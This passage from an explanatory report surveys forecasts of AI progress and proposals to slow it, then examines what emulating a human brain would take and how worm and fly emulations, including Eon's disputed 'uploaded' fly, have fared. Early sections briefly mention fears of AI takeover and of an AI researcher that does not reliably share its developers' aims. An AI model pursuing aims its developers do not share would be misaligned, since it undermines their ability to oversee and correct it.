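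Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect the most extreme dangers in a few years rather than months. Naam's figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google also count against the fastest dates. Still, a year later, FutureSearch found many of the scenario's predictions uncomfortably close to reality, though its forecasters had thought the scenario far-fetched.

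### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit.

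Even if an AI model reads X-rays better than doctors do, a company has to turn it into a product that works with hospital records. Each hospital then has to decide whether to buy it, who checks its answers and who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Then the staff have to change how they work. Making the model twice as accurate would not halve the time these steps take. One scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* similarly attributes slow adoption to customization, security reviews and staff training.

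In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered some common misreadings, including that "normal" means mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood the thesis. If AI's effects on society are delayed by the time it takes to put AI to use, neither a weak model nor the mathematical proofs of 2026 are much evidence for or against their view. They doubt that there is a sensible middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

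But they also make claims about AI itself. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research counts against these claims, though it does not show that a takeoff will follow.

The comparison with earlier technologies is also imperfect because AI can help people adopt it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but AI can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records and help train the staff. That should shorten some of the delays, though it won't settle who is responsible when AI misses a tumor.

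### Growth, jobs and electricity

The revenue of AI companies gives a rough idea of how much people use AI. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $55 billion a year by 2026. A commenter defending the scenario on Second Thoughts wrote that the leading companies' revenue had been behind its predictions on one count but had since risen above them. But revenue doesn't measure how much more customers produce with AI.

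An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about seven times as large in a century. To expand that much in a decade, it would have to grow by about 22% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is about technology, not GDP, and applies only after AI matches human researchers. Ordinary economic growth before then would not refute it.

People disagree about how many jobs AI will take, and how soon. Some researchers predict AI systems that could directly replace people who work remotely at a computer. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, so new kinds of work have replaced old ones before.

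Those professions appeared over 78 years, though. If AI changed work as much within a decade, people would have far less time to retrain, and AI might be able to do many of the new jobs too.

Power and chips limit how widely companies can use AI. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable (November 2026). Grid connections are slow, and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce. If the compute for running AI kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would grow almost a hundredfold in five years. AI can take a larger share of the electricity, but chips would still have to become far more efficient to support that growth. Better software would also help by letting the same chips do more work.

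### Proposals to slow AI down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the process. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies do not yet know how to make an AI researcher reliably share their aims, and that using an unreliable one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training method.

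On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Rival companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, but a White House accord had already allowed them to meet and agree on safety standards, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*.

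OpenAI suggests *perplexity* as the measure, which is another way of stating pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's own models support this objection, since o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. An agreement would probably need several measures, including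 tests of how well a model does AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures motivated by the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. They think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality. They would rather make society more resilient to whatever happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparations that could begin before anyone agrees on a pause, such as spreading data centers across democratic countries and building AI tools that help governments make decisions faster.

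A limit on new models would not stop people from using the ones they already have. If adoption is the slow part, existing AI could keep changing workplaces for years during a pause.

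## What copying a human brain would require

A language model trained on someone's diary can only simulate the writer, not emulate them, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. A million-word diary takes up about six megabytes. Describing the synapses of one human brain would take about two petabytes, over 300 million times as much, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo by djbinder. The estimate assumes 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, to record its strength, its type and what it connects.

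The memo's figures are rough, and djbinder worked out many of them with the AI model Claude, so they need checking.

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behavior, but researchers still have to decide which causes to include. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven scales, and the table shows both ends of each scale.

| Feature | Pure simulation | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
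| Coverage | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Types of cell | One type of neuron | Many types, possibly including cells that aren't neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including the growth and loss of connections |
| Detail within a neuron | – | Several connected compartments |
| Chemicals that adjust many neurons at once | None | Several interacting systems, with feedback |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster |

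A model that meets everything in the right-hand column qualifies as what they call a "minimal brain emulation". It could still be a bad emulation if, for example, it got most of the synapse strengths wrong. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons gives a shorter list of essentials: a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and the influence of hormones and some non-neuronal cells. No existing model of any animal has all of them.

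To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to record its activity, map its structure and turn the results into a running model. Sandberg and Bostrom set out this approach in their 2008 roadmap. All three tasks have become easier since then, though not equally.

### Recording activity

Researchers can record individual neurons by pushing a thin probe covered in electrodes into the brain, which detects spikes to the millisecond but only from nearby neurons. Calcium imaging records many more neurons. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically alter an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium is present. They then fit a window in the skull and film the flashes through a microscope.

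Since 2008, electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand, and calcium imaging has grown from a few thousand to about a million in the mouse cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings now capture about 100 times as much data per second, counting both speed and the number of neurons. But the million-neuron recording took only two frames a second. A busy neuron can fire more than 20 times between frames, so the recording shows that it was active but not exactly when it fired. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough to show each firing, but they are dim, and the bright light they need usually damages the cells within minutes.

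Recording deeper in the brain is harder, because tissue scatters light and microscopes can't pick out individual neurons more than about a millimeter and a half below the surface. Researchers can't use these methods in people at all, because they would have to alter the neurons genetically. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record all 86 billion individually.

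Even a complete recording of a brain's activity would not always show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. In animals, researchers can find out by adding light-sensitive channels to one neuron, activating it with a flash of light and watching whether the other fires. They can't do this in a living human brain.

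Anyone copying a human brain would have to work out what most of its neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Researchers plan to learn how these relate to a neuron's behavior in small animals, where they can measure all three, and then apply what they learn to people. The size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which is encouraging. But nobody can yet predict a neuron's full behavior from its structure and chemistry, and a rule that works in a fish may not work in a person.

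### Mapping structure

The thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometers wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30. A nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart, so it can't show how neurons are connected.

Electron microscopy can. The usual procedure is:

1. Researchers pump chemicals through an animal's brain as they kill it, which fixes the brain's structure in place.
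2. They remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, so that cell membranes stand out.
3. They cut it into slices about 30 nanometers thick.
4. They scan each slice with a beam of electrons. The fastest microscopes use 91 beams at once.
5. Software lines up the images and stacks them into a three-dimensional picture.

The picture shows the shapes of cells in great detail but very little of their chemistry. Two synapses that look alike can respond differently because they have different receptors, the proteins that detect neurotransmitters.

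Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges the tissue so that its fine details can be seen with a light microscope. Researchers fix a thin slice and soak it in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and then add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction and pulls the tissue's molecules apart without changing their arrangement. A second gel can expand it further. After 16-fold expansion, a 25-nanometer gap is 400 nanometers wide, which is large enough to see with a light microscope. Researchers can also attach dyes to particular proteins, including receptors, and have labeled more than 20 proteins in one specimen. Nobody has yet shown that a large brain would expand evenly enough, and a small distortion could break the path of a thin axon.

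The next step is to trace each neuron through the images. This is like taking a stack of photographs of a bowl of spaghetti, each showing one thin slice, and working out which dots belong to the same strand. A neural network does most of the tracing, and other software finds the synapses. The network sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. With an image every 20 nanometers, an axon one millimeter long passes through 50,000 images, so even very rare mistakes matter.

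People then correct the mistakes, which has been the most expensive part of the work. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. PATHFINDER, a 2025 AI system from Google, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If it did equally well on a human brain, the job would still take nearly two million people a full year, so AI would have to do almost all of the proofreading.

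Another solution, from the research organization E11 Bio, is to give each neuron a random combination of up to 18 marker proteins. If a damaged slice interrupts an axon, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the damage. In mice, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But researchers use viruses to deliver the genes for these proteins, and the neurons need time to make the proteins, so the treatment has to begin while the brain is alive and can't help with one that is already preserved.

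In 2008, the only complete connectome was a worm's, which researchers had pieced together from several animals. They have since mapped whole fruit fly brains and a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and experts had fully checked 104 of them when researchers released the data.

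### How long a human scan would take

The time needed to scan a human brain follows from its volume, about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, and the speed of the microscopes. Scanning divides the tissue into tiny cubes called voxels. If each is 10 nanometers across, a cubic millimeter contains 10¹⁵ and the brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. A fast electron microscope averages about 200 million voxels a second, once downtime is included, so one machine would need

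1.2 × 10²¹ / (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

djbinder's memo estimates that scanning a human brain would take 190,000 microscope-years, so 190,000 machines could in principle finish in a year. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues cites a separate, reasonably close estimate of 30,000 microscopes for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years. The memo's calculation gives 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain, or four years with 20 machines. This mouse scan is only a projection, although the memo describes it as if somebody had done it.

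Expansion microscopy is currently slower. In the best demonstration, called LICONN, researchers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in six and a half hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year, so imaging a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Another expansion microscope collects voxels 56 times as fast, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing. The memo assumes that engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

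| | Electron microscopy | Expansion, as demonstrated | Expansion with faster optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope-years | 190,000 | 900,000 | 16,000 |
| Rough cost of scanning | $100 billion | no estimate | $4 billion |
| Raw data, at two bytes per voxel | 2.4 zettabytes | 1 zettabyte per color | 1 zettabyte per color |

The electron microscopy cost is especially uncertain. The machines cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each lasts five years, the scan needs 38,000 of them, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion.

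The last column looks much better, but nobody has built such a microscope. The $4 billion covers 16,000 instruments at $250,000 each, working for one year, and doesn't include the cost of the 1,000 to 2,000 workers needed to prepare the tissue. In the memo, those workers expand blocks a millimeter thick, but the protocol that Zanichelli and colleagues describe uses slices of 0.05 to 0.07 millimeters. An appendix written with Claude's help gives the size of an expanded block as 16 centimeters on each side, but a one-millimeter block expanded 16-fold measures 1.6 centimeters, so the appendix overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. The mistake doesn't affect the number of microscope-years, but it's a reason not to rely on the details.

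Compression could make the images of a human brain manageable to store. Uncompressed, they would take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 million petabytes), and one estimate put the world's total storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would shrink the brain images to about 19,000 petabytes, which a few very large data centers could hold. Once software has extracted the wiring, only the roughly two petabytes that describe the synapses are essential.

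### Costs and dates

Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives a rough forecast for complete emulations rather than scans alone. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on someone first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, a step the Allen Institute puts three to eight years away. Schons says his cost estimates could easily be ten times too low and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

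Mapping the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a map of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the totals to $70 million for a mouse and $86 billion for a human. Schons's estimate of "tens of billions" for a working human emulation therefore requires mapping costs to fall below $1 per neuron. The memo's $4 billion is less than five cents per neuron, but it covers only microscopes.

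Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen sharply. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, that proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons's essay in Asimov Press now suggests five years and $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. Researchers have demonstrated each of these on small pieces of tissue, but nobody has yet used them together on an entire mouse brain, where problems with staining and distortion may be worse.

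### Why a wiring map is not enough

Emulating a brain from its connectome, the map of its neural wiring, also requires knowing how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans for nearly 40 years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully.

They understand some of the missing rules much better than others:

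- Over milliseconds, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires. Biologists have tested equations for this for decades.
- Over seconds, a synapse can get briefly stronger or weaker with use. Fairly simple models fit the measurements.
- Over minutes and hours, synapses change in more lasting ways, through chemical reactions that depend on sleep, stress, hormones and genes.
- Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

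The last two matter most for memory. Most brain models leave them out and keep the synapses frozen. djbinder estimates that an emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Such a copy of a teacher could perhaps read a letter from a former pupil and understand each sentence, but an hour later it would not remember the letter, because its synapses would not have changed. djbinder believes that even the human emulation Schons expects by the late 2040s would probably have this limitation.

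A scan doesn't show the rules by which synapses change. Seeing how a synapse changes over a week would require imaging it at the beginning and the end, but the methods that show every synapse destroy the brain the first time. Researchers can instead stimulate neurons in a dish and measure how the synapses respond. The rule on IBM's learning chip, which depends on which of two neurons fires first, comes from experiments of this kind. Its simple form fails to predict what happens when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts, and nobody knows how well the more complicated versions describe synapses in ordinary life.

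Errors in the rules could change the person. djbinder argues that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and talk, but a drug or a small genetic difference can alter memory and emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be like the original person after years on a strong drug. The evidence is mixed, though. Benzodiazepines, one of the memo's examples, impair memory by changing ordinary signaling between neurons, so they also suggest that small errors in the faster rules could do harm.

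Measuring the slow rules would be a large project. A laboratory would grow human neurons for one to three months, stimulate them in a controlled way, preserve them and measure the chemical changes. The memo puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the memo's estimate for an efficient scan. No one knows how many measurements the project would need. The rules are probably similar from person to person, so researchers might have to pay for most of this work only once, but they would need a new scan for each person.

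Hormones and other signals from the body also constantly affect the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much of the body a copy would need. One view is that a person's skills and moods depend on their particular limbs and body chemistry. The other is that a simple virtual body would be enough, because people who lose limbs or receive new organs remain themselves. The second view seems right about memory and identity, but a transplant patient's body still produces hormones, and an emulation would need some substitute for them.

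### Running the copy

Modelers represent each neuron with equations. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point, as IBM's cat-scale simulation did. More detailed models divide it into compartments and track the electrical currents through each, because a neuron's branches can process signals before they reach the cell body. Nobody has settled how much of this detail a faithful copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

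Computers are now powerful enough to run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain. A team at Fudan University in China used 14,012 graphics chips to simulate about five minutes of brain activity with 86 billion simple neurons. At its fastest, the simulation ran 65 times slower than a real brain. The team estimated the wiring from scans of one member's brain, which measured tissue in three-millimeter cubes containing about two million neurons each on average. Such scans can't show which neurons connect to each other, so the simulation was not a copy of his brain.

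For a more realistic emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues consider a model with five compartments per neuron and synapses that vary with recent use. The computer updates it 10,000 times a second. djbinder's memo puts each synapse at 80,000 operations a second, so all 170 trillion synapses need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The neurons add about 2%.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would cut the total by a factor of 10 to 50, by the memo's estimate. Memory then becomes the main limit. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, and adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles that. Storing some of the numbers less precisely brings the total down to about 3.5 petabytes. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need about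 44,000 of them.

The memo's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. This estimate depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has checked how much of a brain's behavior would survive. But even 44,000 chips is fewer than AI companies already have in a single cluster. This supports the view in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that the main obstacle is experimental data, not hardware.

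According to the memo, a copy could think at most about five times faster than a person, whereas Kurzweil's comparison of circuits and neurons suggested it might think millions of times faster. The chips simulate the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time and have to exchange spikes after each step. At five times normal speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and the neurons' equations take 11 of those. At ten times normal speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the equations alone take. Faster chips or simpler neuron models would raise the limit, but a speed-up of a million would need a very different kind of computer.

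It would also be hard to tell whether a human emulation had worked. Tiny errors grow over time, so even a good copy would soon differ from the original in exactly which neurons fire. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any difference smaller than the brain's own variation when it repeats the same task. Researchers can apply that test to a small animal whose neurons they can record. For a person, they would have only sparse recordings and the copy's behavior, and a good simulation could pass a behavioral test without having the person's memories.

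### Preserved brains and the neuroscientists' survey

Since scanning destroys the brain anyway, people could preserve a brain now and scan it later with better microscopes. In 2015, Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method that fixes a brain with chemicals, replaces much of its water with antifreeze and stores it at −135°C. Electron microscope images of rabbit and pig brains preserved this way showed neurons and synapses that looked intact, and the method won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation.

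This is good evidence that a preserved brain can keep its wiring for a long time. But electron microscopes don't show most molecules, so the brain may not keep everything that matters. The fixative kills the tissue, so the preserved brain can't be revived, and no one has read a memory from one. The animals were healthy and under anesthetic when the procedure began. A person who dies in a hospital may go without blood flow for hours before preservation begins, which damages the brain and makes it harder for the chemicals to reach every part.

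Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation in a 2025 survey, *What are memories made of?* About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but respondents disagreed about which physical details matter. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in principle extract any long-term memories from a static picture of a brain's structure, and a similar chance that a preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation.

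Those odds are high for something nobody has done, but they are the respondents' judgments rather than measurements. Extracting one memory would also be far easier than recovering a whole person. The neuroscientists were much more cautious than Schons about timing. Their median date for the first human emulation was around 2125.

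## What emulations of worms and flies have shown

Researchers can test how much an animal's wiring reveals about it, because they have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of a worm and of a fruit fly's brain. If the wiring were enough, a model built from it should move, react and learn as the animal does. Nobody has built a model that does all this yet, although one model of the fly's brain has predicted what particular neurons do surprisingly well.

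### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons through printed microscope images with colored pens. Even with so few neurons, the worm can search for food, find the temperature it prefers, and learn to approach smells it associates with food.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of a worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it heads toward food in a realistic zigzag, and removing the connections between its neurons disrupts the movement. But it does little else that a worm does, and it can't learn because its synapses stay fixed.

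Building BAAIWorm required much more than the wiring. Synapse strengths were missing, so the team had a computer search for values that made the model's activity resemble recordings from real worms. They checked the electrical behavior of only five neurons against direct measurements, and estimated the behavior of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. Many different sets of strengths might fit the same recordings, so a good fit doesn't show that the team found the right ones.

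Signals also travel outside the wiring. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, a class of molecules that can act this way, and as of 2025 no worm model included them. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

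Another team trained neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A network trained on that many recordings would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### The fruit fly model of 2024

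In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a working model of the brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

The team used simple spiking neurons, much like those on IBM's chips. The number of synapses determines how strongly one neuron affects another. If neuron A has 30 synapses onto neuron B, and neuron C has ten, a spike in A affects B three times as much as a spike in C. The team used software predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. They took the other settings from earlier studies, adjusted only the effect of a single synapse, and did not train the model on behavior.

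The team then activated sensory neurons in the model, looked at which other neurons fired, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Most of the tests involved the proboscis, the tube a fly extends to eat.

| Prediction | Result in real flies |
|---|---|
| Ten known types of feeding neuron respond to sugar | All ten do |
| Which of those ten types can make the proboscis extend | Right for eight |
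| Activating any of 11 cell types, out of 106 tested, extends the proboscis | Ten of the 11 did, and so did four of the other 95 |
| Silencing any of six types of neuron makes flies respond less to water | Five of the six did |
| One of two groups of touch neurons in the antennae strongly activates a key grooming neuron, and the other doesn't | Correct |

The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e suppress feeding, which surprised researchers because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to food. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

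The team tested 164 predictions, and 91% were correct. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 106 cell types in the third row have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting no effect for all of them would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding that row's experiment, 84% of the predictions were correct.

Better evidence comes from a test in which the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar neurons always made the main proboscis motor neuron fire when the model used the real strengths, but it did so in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths. So the model's success depended on the fly's actual wiring.

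The model's mistakes also make sense. All its neurons are silent until something activates them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has nothing to inhibit. The model was wrong about one such cell type, Phantom, and about Usnea, a cell type that probably uses neuropeptides. These results are good evidence that wiring explains much of how a taste or a touch leads to a quick reaction. They are little evidence about hunger, learning or memory, which the model leaves out.

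### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across sand toward slices of banana, stops to clean itself, and eats, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. On 8 March the company's head, Michael Andregg, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that this was "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

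Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, describes how the team had joined existing parts. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu now works at Eon. Other groups had made the model of the fly's visual system and the virtual body, which has 87 joints. The parts run in a loop:

1. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
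2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the body. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the rest of the body, but Eon used only a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affected movement. Eon described the visual activity as "decorative" and said it had little influence on what the fly did.

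So the brain model only chose among a few actions, and the controllers carried them out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the controllers can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step, which would hide the brain model's mistakes.

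Andregg did not explain the 91% figure, and a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behavior could not work out what it meant. It probably comes from the 2024 paper, where 91% of tested predictions held. If so, it measures how well a brain without a body predicted the effects of particular neurons, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. The launch text, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, also gives 95% accuracy for the earlier model. That matches the experiment on 106 cell types, where 101 predictions were right.

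Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Robin Hanson, another of the company's advisers, reposted Hayworth's comment. Hayworth later accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who will one day do it properly. The Mindplex article also calls "uploaded" overhype but describes the preliminary results as encouraging.

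Andregg replied that uploading comes in different levels. By that standard, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any other model that uses a wiring map. Shiu conceded that Eon's simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Eon's technical post also says that the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behavior. The post describes the work fairly, but far fewer people read it than saw the announcement.

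### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, posted two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues built a deliberately absurd model by connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body.

Sensors in the fly's body sent signals about the position and movement of its legs to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, in random combinations. The activity then spread through the worm's wiring, which the team did not alter. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The team trained only this network, using reinforcement learning to make the legs move like those of real flies.

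The result walked very realistically, but the worm's wiring can't contain a copy of how a fly walks. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The trained network had simply learned to turn whatever the worm's neurons did into steps.

Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of a faithful brain model. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a virtual fly's brain works like a real one. A faithful model would walk properly 95% of the time, and an unfaithful one with a trained network attached would do so 90% of the time. Seeing the fly walk raises the probability to only

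(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5%

If unfaithful models managed to walk only 5% of the time, the same observation would raise it to 68%.

A virtual fly can walk without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies using an ordinary artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead gave their controller the exact structure of the fly's connectome. The important comparison for a model like theirs is with the same network with its connections scrambled.

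The digital sphinx may not closely resemble Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's post describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In both models, though, the ability to walk comes from outside the connectome. Brunton had some connection to Eon, which had approached her in 2025 about a collaboration that never happened.

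eLife published three reviews of the unrevised study. All three reviewers valued its warning but wanted more evidence. The first asked Brunton and colleagues to test their claim that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well in place of the worm's brain. The second and third suspected that the worm's wiring might be contributing something useful, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic. The third also doubted that the model was meaningless, and asked how its makers could have discovered that it was bad if they hadn't known from the start.

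### Newer maps of flies and fish

The FlyWire map covers only the brain, but a fly coordinates its legs largely in its ventral nerve cord, which is similar to our spinal cord. Researchers have since mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. This map contains about 166,000 neurons, 33,000 of them in the cord.

Another team's map of the brain and nerve cord appeared in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* shows that the neurons driving each part of the body are influenced mostly by sensors in the same part. A leg's sensors, for example, mainly affect that leg. Eon's fly has none of these local loops. Modelers could now simulate the nerve cord instead of using ready-made controllers, though they would still need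 to know how its signals move the muscles.

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a living fish's brain. One team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish about once a second for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual task. They trained a model on eight of the tasks and tested it on the ninth, where it predicted the next second of activity more accurately than later activity. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the same fish's connectome within a year or so, which would let modelers check predictions from the wiring against activity in the same brain. Another team has already tested predictions from wiring on a smaller scale, using a model of about 3,000 neurons from one fish's brainstem. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20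 other fish.

### Tests for a claimed upload

These experiments suggest what evidence anyone claiming to have uploaded an animal should provide. The table compares the 2024 brain model with what Eon reported about its complete virtual fly.

| Test | 2024 brain model | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fail when the wiring is random or shuffled? | Yes, for feeding | No result reported |
| Does it get behavior right that its makers did not use to build it? | Often, for feeding and grooming | No result reported |
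| Does silencing a neuron have the same effect as in the animal? | Usually | No result reported |
| Do its neurons fire as they do in the living animal? | Partly | No result reported |
| Does its behavior change with hunger and experience? | No | No |
| Does it have the memories of one particular animal? | No | No |

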